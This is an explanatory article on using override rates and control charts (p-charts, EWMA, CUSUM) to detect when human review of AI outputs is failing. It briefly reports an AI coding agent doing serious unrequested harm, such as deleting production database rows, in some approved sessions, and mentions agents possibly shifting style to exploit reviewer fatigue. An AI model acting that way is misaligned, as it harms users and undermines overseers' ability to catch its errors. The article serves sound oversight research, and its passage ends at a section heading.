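# Monitoring human override behaviour statistically as an early warning that oversight of AI is failing

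## What is being monitored, and what would count as oversight failing?

Override monitoring is the statistical study of how people use their power to reject an AI system's proposals. Many organisations let an AI system draft a decision, grade an exam or suggest a command, and ask a person to approve the result before it takes effect. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Organisations can log each approval or refusal. Hospitals already track comparable events with control charts, which are plots used to distinguish ordinary variation from changes worth investigating. An organisation that applied the same methods to refusals might discover before an accident that its reviewers have stopped catching mistakes.

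### A review queue and its log

When the coding agent Claude Code proposes to run a command or change a file, the software developer using it sees a prompt and answers yes or no. According to documentation from Anthropic, which makes the agent, each decision can leave a record in the employer's monitoring system. The record contains a timestamp, the name of the tool the agent proposed to use, the decision ("accept" or "reject"), a user identifier for the reviewer, and a request identifier that links the decision to the model call behind it, and so to the AI version. It includes the command itself only if an administrator turns on a further setting. The time the developer spent on the prompt comes from a separate trace that is off by default, and no field records whether the decision was right.

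A reviewer overrides an AI by rejecting, reversing or changing what it proposed or did. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of AI outputs shown to reviewers, and the acceptance rate is the remainder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an override rate of 3% for permission prompts, while users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The company interprets the 3% as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. This interpretation may well be right, but it appears in an announcement that an automated check will replace the human approver by default. Careful reviewers would also have a 3% override rate if about 3% of commands deserved refusal.

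The denominator of the override rate should include only decisions made by people. Saved rules accept many commands, and the log marks these decisions as automatic, so they can be excluded. When a developer answers "don't ask again", later matching commands skip the review queue, which changes its case mix, meaning the types and difficulty of the cases people review. However, in sessions that run through Anthropic's software kit for building agents, these later matches carry the same label as the developer's original approval. Counting by label would treat them as new human approvals, and the override rate would fall even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

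Decision latency is the time between an output appearing and the reviewer's decision. Fatigue drift is a gradual change in override rate, latency or catch rate (defined below) as workload or time on task builds up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an everyday form, "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Workload alone can make close attention impossible. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

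Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a well-rested reviewer can show it on the first case of the morning. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, includes cases where clinicians accept a suggestion that contradicts their own judgement.

### The quantity the log leaves out

Three further rates describe what review achieves. The AI error rate (e) is the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong. The catch rate (h) is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate (f) is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. Oversight fails when the catch rate falls so low that review no longer gives the protection it was meant to provide. Calculating h requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which the log does not record.

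Other definitions judge oversight by its consequences. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Harm is ultimately what matters, but it is hard to monitor because it appears late and a bad month may be due to chance. The catch rate measures an earlier step, the detection of failures, and Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the ability to do this the fundamental requirement of oversight. They also describe systems that include a person only to satisfy a formal requirement. Such a person may sign every form on time without catching any failures.

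No single number defines failure. A 50% catch rate might be enough where a second check follows, but far too low where the reviewer is the last safeguard against deleting a database. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two possible minimum standards. The person and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Both standards use overall accuracy, so needless overrides count against the reviewer as well as missed errors.

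### What it takes to catch an error

To override a wrong output, a reviewer has to tell it apart from correct ones and be willing to act. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this with signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people pick out a signal, here an error, from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report one, given the evidence they perceive.

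Gaube and colleagues break the task down further. Cues to the error have to be available, and the reviewer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. For example, even a careful developer can't see that a command will affect the wrong server if the prompt hides which server it is. Once enough evidence has accumulated to justify intervening, the reviewer also needs the authority, the skill and a workable way to do so.

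Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and for the decision threshold, or criterion (c). For a reviewer of AI outputs they become:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve below which that proportion lies, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, and a higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting.

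In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI judges that score teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. Suppose the catch rate then drops to 20%. If the false-override rate also drops, to 2.4%, d′ is still 1.13, so the experts discriminate as well as before but have become more reluctant to object. If the false-override rate stays at 10%, d′ falls to 0.44, which means they have become worse at telling errors from correct outputs. The experts miss 80% of the errors in both cases, but the remedies may differ. Training might help experts who can't see the errors, while those who are reluctant to object may need more time or a manager who accepts delays.

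Noticing an error may also barely change what a person does next. The experts in *EduPanel* gave clearly lower agreement scores to planted errors than to correct outputs, yet they revised their own ratings almost as often after a correct output (17% of instances) as after a planted error (21%). A log of revisions alone would have missed most of what they noticed.

Reviewers are sometimes right to demand stronger evidence before objecting to an AI's output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the evidence threshold that maximises expected value: the odds that an output is correct, multiplied by what is at stake in a correct output and divided by what is at stake in a wrong one. If the AI error rate falls from 10% to 1%, those odds rise from 9 to 99. With the stakes unchanged, an ideal reviewer would demand eleven times stronger evidence before objecting, and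 would catch a smaller share of errors without having become careless. This could still count as oversight failing if the few remaining errors were the ones the organisation most wanted a person to stop.

A reviewer's threshold can also shift without a visible change in accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether word puzzles contained a given theme. People who saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI (c was lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 when explanations came with the recommendation). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A "hit" in this experiment meant correctly identifying a theme, not catching an AI error, so the study did not directly measure catch rates. It does suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a reviewer's threshold has shifted.

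### Which direction is the warning?

In the developer's queue, the AI proposes and a person approves. Approving takes the least effort, so a reviewer who has stopped checking overrides less, and the concern is a falling override rate. In clinical warning software, the AI output is a warning that a doctor's prescription may be dangerous, and the doctor can override it by dismissing it. Dismissing a warning takes the least effort, so here the concern is a rising override rate.

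The definition of oversight failure needs adjusting for warnings. A doctor who dismisses every warning has a catch rate of 100%, because every false alarm is dismissed, but gives patients no protection. The doctor's false-override rate is also 100%, because every correct warning is dismissed too. A developer who approves everything has a rate of zero on both measures. In both cases the catch rate, h, equals the false-override rate, f, so the decision does not depend on whether the AI was right.

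Neither a high nor a low override rate is good in itself. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations check rejection rates, reasons for rejection and time spent on review, and that people read individual cases alongside these numbers. It also cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight.

The rate also changes when only the AI changes. Schlicker and colleagues made such a change in an experiment with 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians. Each classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI whose accuracy the researchers cut from 90% in the first ten cases to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The participants' final answers fell from 81% correct to 58%. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy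 of those unaided answers did not decline, so the drop came from the AI's advice rather than a loss of skill. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

A chart of the participants' overrides would have revealed more than they reported. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the override rate equalled the participants' accuracy, 58%. In the first block, the accuracy figures allow an override rate of at most about 29%, even if participants caught every AI error. The rate therefore at least doubled during a malfunction that most participants never mentioned. This was an easy case, because the AI failed completely and the sound and picture in the last block were deliberately mismatched. But it shows how override data can expose a failing AI, which is a different problem from a failing reviewer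 and needs a different fix. The reviewers also did poorly, accepting about four in ten wrong outputs in the last block.

An indicator's timing matters as much as its direction, because a leading indicator moves before the harm, while a lagging one counts harm that has already happened. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved ones, the model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. That rate is a lagging indicator. A falling override rate can come earlier, but it falls because reviewers are already catching less, so it precedes the harm only by the time missed errors take to do damage. Review latency might fall sooner, if reviewers start to hurry before they start to miss errors.

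### The proposal

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose watching several of these traces together, which they call behavioral monitoring. They argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs, so organisations should measure the quality of oversight.

Their time-based signatures are review time that drops while approval rates stay constant, and review time that fails to grow as the agent's operations become more complex. They cite experiments by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues on AI-assisted decisions for these signatures. The Claude Code trace could provide the review times, but someone would have to add a measure of complexity.

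Override signatures track whether users disagree with the agent less over time or as its work gets more complex. The idea comes from a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues on alert fatigue in clinical software. Because that software issues warnings, the worrying sign there is a rise in overrides, whereas for agents it is a fall.

Mitchell and colleagues add two measures. The first, evidence-seeking signatures, tracks whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, on the reasoning that someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. Measuring this requires logging the questions reviewers ask or the files they open, as well as whether they accept or reject the agent's work. The second checks whether the agent's style shifts as signs of user fatigue increase, for example towards text that is more confident or easier to skim.

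Planted errors, called canaries, are outputs known to be wrong that are placed in the queue to see whether the reviewer catches them. The precedent is airport X-ray screening. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, moved to other work or retrained.

This position paper reports no trial of any of these measures. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is open to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to optimise it. They are more confident about the override signature than the data justify. They say a declining rate of disagreement would suggest "growing acquiescence rather than improving agent quality", but users would also disagree less with a better agent. Planted errors avoid that ambiguity because someone knows the right answer in advance.

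## Why can the same override rate mean a better AI or a worse reviewer?

People override an AI in two situations: when its output is wrong and they catch it, and when its output is right and they reject it anyway. The override rate, r, adds the two together:

r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The first term, the AI error rate multiplied by the catch rate, is the share of all outputs that were wrong and that the reviewer overrode. The second is the share that the reviewer overrode even though they were correct. A log of decisions gives r but none of the three quantities on the right, and one equation isn't enough to solve for three unknowns.

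Suppose a team reviews 1,000 AI outputs a week and 100 of them are wrong (e = 10%). The reviewers catch 80 of the errors (h = 80%) and mistakenly reject 27 of the 900 correct outputs (f = 3%). They therefore override 107 outputs, a rate of 10.7%, and miss 20 errors.

A few months later, the override rate has dropped to about 4.5%. Perhaps a new version of the AI makes only 20 errors per 1,000 outputs. Reviewers who are as careful as before catch 16 of them and mistakenly reject 29 correct outputs, so they make 45 overrides and let 4 errors through. Or perhaps the AI is the same and the reviewers have started to skim. They now catch 30 of the 100 errors, and because they object less often, they mistakenly reject only 15 correct outputs (f = 1.7%). They also make 45 overrides, but let 70 errors through.

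A steady rate can be just as misleading. If the AI's error rate doubles to 20% while tired reviewers' catch rate falls to 45% and their false-override rate to 2.1%, the override rate is still 10.7%, but 110 errors get through per 1,000 decisions instead of 20. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a decline that went undetected in routine use, in which a sepsis model's risk estimates drifted away from patients' actual risk.

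| Situation | e | h | f | Override rate | Errors getting through (share of all outputs) | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 80% | 3% | 10.7% | 2% | 75% |
| Better AI | 2% | 80% | 3% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 35% |
| Worse reviewers | 10% | 30% | 1.7% | 4.5% | 7% | 66% |
| Worse AI and tired reviewers | 20% | 45% | 2.1% | 10.7% | 11% | 84% |

### Why checking the overrides is not enough

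Having an expert check the overrides, which are few, would separate the correct ones from the false ones, but the result could mislead a manager. When the AI improves, the share of overrides that are right drops from 75% to 35%, because few errors remain to be caught while false overrides continue. With the worse AI and tired reviewers, 84% of overrides are right. A manager who judged reviewers by this share would rate the tired team higher, even though it let 110 errors through.

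The check also leaves the catch rate unknown. If reviewers correctly override 1.6% of all outputs, they might be catching 80% of the errors of an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, or 16% of the errors of one that is wrong 10% of the time. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine accepted outputs as well, or plant errors.

The formula also shows why the override rate is a poor measure of the catch rate. It is a weighted average of the catch rate h and the false-override rate f, with weights e and 1 − e, so when the AI is usually right, almost all the weight falls on f. At the starting values, a change of one percentage point in the false-override rate moves the override rate by 0.9 points, while the same change in the catch rate moves it by only 0.1 points. With the better AI, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 30% would lower the override rate by only one point, from 4.5% to 3.5%.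 A harmless drop in false overrides from 3% to 2% would lower it by about the same amount.

As AI errors become very rare, the override rate approaches f, which may stay well above zero. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but still less than its reliability warrants. Some overrides of a very good AI may therefore happen only because reviewers doubt it more than they should.

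Clinical data give similar reasons for caution. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies. Clinicians and AI agreed as much as 81% of the time, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied considerably. The researchers consider both the agreement rate and the rate at which people change their minds after seeing the AI's answer insufficient measures of that influence.

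### Changes in the queue

The override rate can also change when neither the AI nor the reviewers have changed. Suppose developers override 3% of routine commands and 21% of risky ones. If 30% of commands are risky, the overall rate is 8.4%. If the share of risky commands drops to 10% the next month, the overall rate falls to 4.8%, even though the developers treat each type of command as before. A risk-adjusted control chart can account for this shift if the log records the type of case behind each decision.

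Changes to escalation thresholds, the rules for which outputs go to a person, have a similar effect. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and sends the 200 it is least certain about to reviewers. If those 200 contain 40 of the errors, the AI error rate in the queue is 20%. Reviewers with a catch rate of 80% and a false-override rate of 3% would override 18.4% of what they see. If the organisation becomes more cautious and sends them 400 outputs, containing 46 of the errors, the error rate in the queue drops to 11.5% and the override rate to 11.9%. The number of errors that escape, counting those in outputs nobody reviewed, falls from 18 to about 13, even though the lower override rate looks like a decline in scrutiny.

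Organisations have good reasons to adjust these thresholds. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* suggests automating decisions where the AI is confident and directing human attention to harder cases. That would tend to raise the error rate among reviewed outputs, and the override rate with it. Replacing one AI with another of almost equal accuracy can also substantially change the review queue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

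A model update can change what kinds of errors the AI makes as well as how many. In the teaching-video study, *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off the correct score, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four off. An update that removed only the largest errors would lower the average catch rate, even though the experts would be just as good at spotting errors of any given size. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people using AI to report illegal online content. Their odds of identifying the right legal provision were about ten times higher (confidence interval about 4 to 28) when the AI's mistake was plainly out of scope than when it was a near miss.

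However, larger errors are not always easier to catch. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment in which 292 students predicted other people's maths test results from short profiles, with recommendations from a statistical model or from other people. The students were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller adjustments. Overall, their changes made the predictions less accurate. The short profiles probably gave them little to check a recommendation against, whereas the *EduPanel* experts could watch the video. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers will catch the worst errors, or that frequent changes to the AI's output improve it.

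### Changes in how people review, and who does it

Override rates can depend on whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues expected participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice to be better at rejecting bad advice. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, this group overrode 52% of the AI's outputs, while participants who saw the AI's answer first overrode 65%. A hospital that switched from one design to the other might see its override rate change even if the AI and the doctors' skill stayed the same.

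Feedback on some cases can also affect how people judge others. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people on a medical image-labelling platform judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. Participants received feedback on the right answer for a third of the images. Of the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. Raising the proportion of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50% led participants to miss fewer cancerous cells among the other images and raise more false alarms, both when they answered yes or no and when they estimated a probability. They worked without AI advice, but a new training programme for AI reviewers could plausibly shift h and f in the same way.

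Staff turnover can change a team's override rate because reviewers differ in how readily they accept AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on a task that involved AI advice. Members of the public switched from their own answer to incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for the cadets. The experiment didn't follow a team as its members changed, but a gap that wide could easily alter a pooled override rate after a round of hiring. Comparing each reviewer with their own earlier record removes the effect of turnover.

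### A better AI can itself make reviewers worse

A better AI may make the reviewer worse, although the worked example treated the two as rival explanations. Checking is useful only when the AI is wrong, so a reviewer gains less from it as errors become rarer. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model in which higher AI accuracy can reduce human effort for this reason.

As an AI improves, its reviewer's incentive to check it could weaken sharply. Suppose a reviewer receives a bonus B for each correct final decision, and catching a fraction h of the AI's errors takes effort worth h²/2. If the AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases, checking raises the expected bonus by B·e·h, so the reviewer does best by choosing h = B·e. A bonus of 8 units produces a catch rate of 80% when the AI's error rate is 10%, but only 16% when it is 2%. Restoring the 80% would take a bonus of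 40. Without false overrides, the override rate in this model is B·e², so with a bonus of 8, cutting the error rate to a fifth cuts the override rate to a twenty-fifth, from 8% to 0.32%.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, building on work by Bastani and Cachon. Under any scheme that pays only for observed accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Their solution is to plant errors and pay people for catching them. They assume that reviewers know the AI's error rate and care only about pay and effort. A radiologist worried about missing a tumour has other reasons to look carefully, so the theorem describes a pressure on reviewers but doesn't predict how a particular team will behave.

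Even motivated people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If the targets are AI errors, a more accurate AI makes them rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

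Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. That kept cancers at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted ones. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study, they missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that no patient's care depended on the laboratory readings, but one might expect that to make radiologists less careful. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport security officers and for drivers watching for road hazards.

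Together, the experiments suggest that searchers require more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. At low prevalence, searchers' decision threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because the analysis showed signs of publication bias. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Both accounts could be partly right, and both predict that searchers catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare.

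*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that false alarms usually fall as well, and that people decide more quickly that nothing is there. A better AI could therefore lower the override rate in three ways at once: fewer errors, a smaller share of errors caught, and fewer false overrides.

The effect may not carry over fully to reviewing AI. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses at low prevalence even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each decision strengthens the effect, and many people who review AI get none. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead count more borderline items as targets when real ones become rare. A reviewer who did this with AI errors would catch more of them but also make more false overrides.

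The more direct evidence comes from *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024). Participants searched for a T among L-like shapes while a simulated AI drew a box around the letter it identified as the T. The AI's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. When the box surrounded an L and the image had no T, participants only had to look inside the box to spot the mistake. They almost always spotted it with a poor AI, but did so significantly less often with the 95% accurate one. However, each participant in that group saw only two such mistakes, and a follow-up with AIs that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate found no significant effect of accuracy. The type of error had a clearer effect. Participants were worst at noticing a T that the AI had failed to mark, and found fewer of these than people who searched without any AI.

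Reviewers may also be more vigilant just after seeing the AI fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that this vigilance fades quickly. A better AI would fail less often, and so would trigger it less often.

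A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm in ordinary operation. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the errors that get through still fall from 2% of outputs to 0.8%. Even a reviewer who approved everything would let through only 2%, the same as at the start. The lower catch rate matters if the AI later starts making more errors, because reviewers have got used to finding few.

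### What overrides reveal when the AI breaks

Schlicker and colleagues staged such a breakdown in the heart-sound experiment, after telling all 48 participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Only six participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice, confidence in that first answer declined although its accuracy didn't. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

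The published accuracy figures put limits on how often they overrode it. With only two possible answers, normal or abnormal, a final answer is correct if the participant accepts a correct output or overrides a wrong one. Accuracy, A, is therefore (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·h. Combining this with the override formula eliminates f:

r = (1 − e) − A + 2·e·h

In the first block, e was 10% and A was 81.45%, so r = 8.55% + 0.2·h. Because the catch rate h must lie between 0 and 100%, the override rate r was between about 9% and 29%, or 41 to 137 of the block's 480 decisions. In the last block, where every correct answer was an override, the override rate was 58%, or 280 of 480 decisions.

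The jump is clearest in the pooled data because each person saw only ten cases per block and individual results varied widely. In the last block, the standard deviation of both their accuracy and their override rates was 25 percentage points. Pooling 48 people's decisions averages out much of that variation. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and AI developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect malfunctions, using tools that track shifts across many cases.

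An analyst who didn't know the AI had broken could still reasonably guess it from a jump this large. If the AI had stayed 90% accurate, participants would have had to override more than half of its correct outputs to reach a 58% override rate. A whole group would be unlikely to do that at once unless something they shared had changed, such as the AI, the cases or the interface.

However, participants may have been reacting to the mismatched sound and picture in the last block instead of the bad advice. The blocks always came in the same order, so practice or fatigue could also have contributed. Many participants were still students and nearly half had no professional experience, although adjusting for experience didn't change the main conclusions. The task was also a single judgement in a quiet room, without a patient or the rest of the medical record.

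Few real faults take an AI from 90% accuracy to zero. Suppose participants had also caught 58% of errors in the first block, which would imply a false-override rate of about 16% and an override rate of 20%. A fault that doubled the AI's error rate from 10% to 20% would then raise the override rate only to about 24%. If the catch rate also fell from 58% to 37%, the override rate would stay at 20%.

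## How does a control chart detect a change in override behaviour?

A team that overrides 10% of AI outputs will average 20 overrides a month on 200 cases, but the count will fall anywhere between 12 and 28 in about 95% of months, even if the AI, the cases and the reviewers stay the same. A control chart shows how large this ordinary variation should be, so that a manager investigates only changes that chance would rarely produce. *Plotting basic control charts* (Mohammed, 2008) calls the ordinary variation common-cause and variation beyond it special-cause. To reduce common-cause variation, a manager has to change the process itself, for instance by giving reviewers more time per case. When special-cause variation appears, the manager needs to find out what changed.

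Many organisations plot their data without control limits. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which only 6% of 1,488 charts from 30 English hospital boards had limits to show the role of chance. The limits may matter for patients, since *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* cites a randomised trial that linked control chart use to fewer adverse outcomes of surgery.

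A chart of overrides can show that the rate has changed, and roughly when, but not why.

The main example here is a fall in the override rate from 10% to 5%, which is realistic. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The reviewers asked for changes in 11.2% of reviews in the first tenth of their experience and 5.6% in the last tenth.

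### The monthly p-chart

The simplest chart is the p-chart, which Walter Shewhart's work on manufacturing inspired about a century ago. It plots the override rate for each period, with a centre line at the baseline rate r₀ and limits three standard errors ("three sigma") away:

limits = r₀ ± 3·√(r₀(1 − r₀)/n)

Here n is the number of cases in the period. With a baseline override rate of 10% and 200 cases a month, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points and the limits are 3.6% and 16.4%. A month with seven or fewer overrides falls below the lower limit.

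If the true rate drops to 5%, each month has only a 21% chance of falling below the lower limit, so the manager would wait 4.7 months on average, or about 940 cases, for a signal. The same limit makes false alarms rare. If the rate did not change, about one month in 2,000 would fall below it.

Extra rules make the chart more sensitive but also cause more false alarms. Neuburger and colleagues also count it as a signal when two out of three consecutive points lie beyond the two-sigma limits, or when eight in a row lie on the same side of the centre line. The lower two-sigma limit in the example is 5.8%. At the new rate, 70% of months fall below it, so the two-out-of-three rule has a 78% chance of signalling within three months.

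*Impact of clinical decision support on controlled substance prescribing* (Seymour, Wally et al., 2023) used a monthly p-chart to track how prescribers responded to automated warnings that a patient seemed at risk from opioids or benzodiazepines. Between January 2016 and July 2019, prescribers cancelled the prescription, at least at first, in 18.1% of 555,626 encounters with a warning, so they overrode the warning in about 82%. Cancellations were consistently high from early 2017 to May 2018 compared with a 2016 baseline. The timing didn't match the launch of new tools in March and October 2017, and the researchers suspected other causes, such as growing awareness of the opioid crisis.

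At about 13,000 warnings a month, three-sigma limits around 18% are only one percentage point above and below it. Differences that matter little in practice can cross such narrow limits, especially when rates vary more than chance alone would produce.

### A running average

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, avoids waiting for the end of the month. It updates after every decision:

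E_t = λ·y_t + (1 − λ)·E_(t−1)

The value y_t is 1 for an override and 0 for an acceptance, and λ is the weight given to the newest decision. Older decisions gradually lose influence as new ones arrive. With λ = 0.01 and a current average of 10%, an acceptance lowers the average to 9.9% and an override raises it to 10.9%.

After a few hundred cases, this average has a standard error of √(r₀(1 − r₀)·λ/(2 − λ)), or 2.1 percentage points, the same as a monthly rate from 199 cases. If the override rate suddenly falls from 10% to 5%, the average moves halfway to the new rate in about 69 cases. A manager can read the average as an estimate of the current override rate.

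### Adding up the evidence

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It tests for a specific change and keeps a running score of the evidence for it:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

The score starts at zero, and the chart signals when it reaches a chosen threshold. The weight W_t is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of how probable the latest decision is at the new rate divided by how probable it is at the baseline rate. For a fall from 10% to 5%:

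- an override adds ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.693
- an acceptance adds ln(0.95/0.90) = +0.054

An acceptance is weak evidence that the override rate has fallen, because acceptances are common at both rates. An override is half as likely at the new rate, so it counts strongly against a fall and cancels about 13 acceptances. The score tends to rise whenever the true override rate is below about 7.2%. The score can't go below zero, so a long period of frequent overrides doesn't leave a negative score that would hide a later decline.

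A short sequence with a threshold of 4 shows the arithmetic:

| Decisions | Added to the score | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 acceptances | +1.081 | 1.081 |
| 1 override | −0.693 | 0.388 |
| 10 acceptances | +0.541 | 0.929 |
| 1 override | −0.693 | 0.236 |
| 3 acceptances | +0.162 | 0.398 |
| 1 override | −0.693 | 0 (instead of −0.295) |
| 40 acceptances | +2.163 | 2.163 |
| 1 override | −0.693 | 1.470 |
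| 47 acceptances | +2.541 | 4.011: signal |

The chart signals after 124 decisions, four of which were overrides. Only the 88 decisions made since the score was last at zero contributed to the signal.

The average run length measures how well a chart performs. It is the mean number of cases before a signal, either with no change (a false alarm) or after a change (the detection delay). A standard approximation needs only the threshold K and the average step, which is +0.0167 per case at the new rate and −0.0207 at the old one:

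cases to detection ≈ (K − 1 + exp(−K))/0.0167

cases between false alarms ≈ (exp(K) − K − 1)/0.0207

With K = 4, these give about 180 cases to detection and about 2,400 between false alarms. The approximation ignores how far an override can carry the score past zero before the rule stops it. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes a more accurate method, which treats the possible scores as the states of a Markov chain and calculates how long the chain takes to reach the threshold. This method gives about 195 cases to detection and about 3,200 between false alarms, so the approximation was close on detection time but overstated how often false alarms occur.

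Even 195 cases is a lot for one person. The 400 reviewers in the study by Yu and colleagues had a median of 17 reviews each, and only 52 had 50 or more. Individual charts would have been nearly useless for most of them, but a pooled chart could have worked. The rate at which reviewers requested changes fell from about 11% in the first two tenths of their experience to 8.0% in the third. A CUSUM designed to detect a halving of the rate would have signalled, on average, about 400 reviews into that third tenth, which contained about 1,140. This assumes that the decisions were independent and that the chart ordered reviews by each reviewer's experience instead of by date.

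Average run lengths can also mislead, because individual run lengths vary widely. If false alarms are 3,200 cases apart on average, about a quarter of charts will give one within their first 1,000 cases. In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) therefore set the threshold by the chance of a false alarm in a fixed period. They simulate many histories in which nothing changes, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only, say, 5% of those scores exceed. Free software, such as the package described in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), can run similar simulations.

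Hubig and colleagues applied this method to 261 charts of hospital performance in Bavaria, and 34 signalled. If nothing had changed, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 13 signals. But they couldn't always keep the rate that low for hospitals with very few cases. In one simulation, a hospital with seven patients a year had a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

### Which chart is faster?

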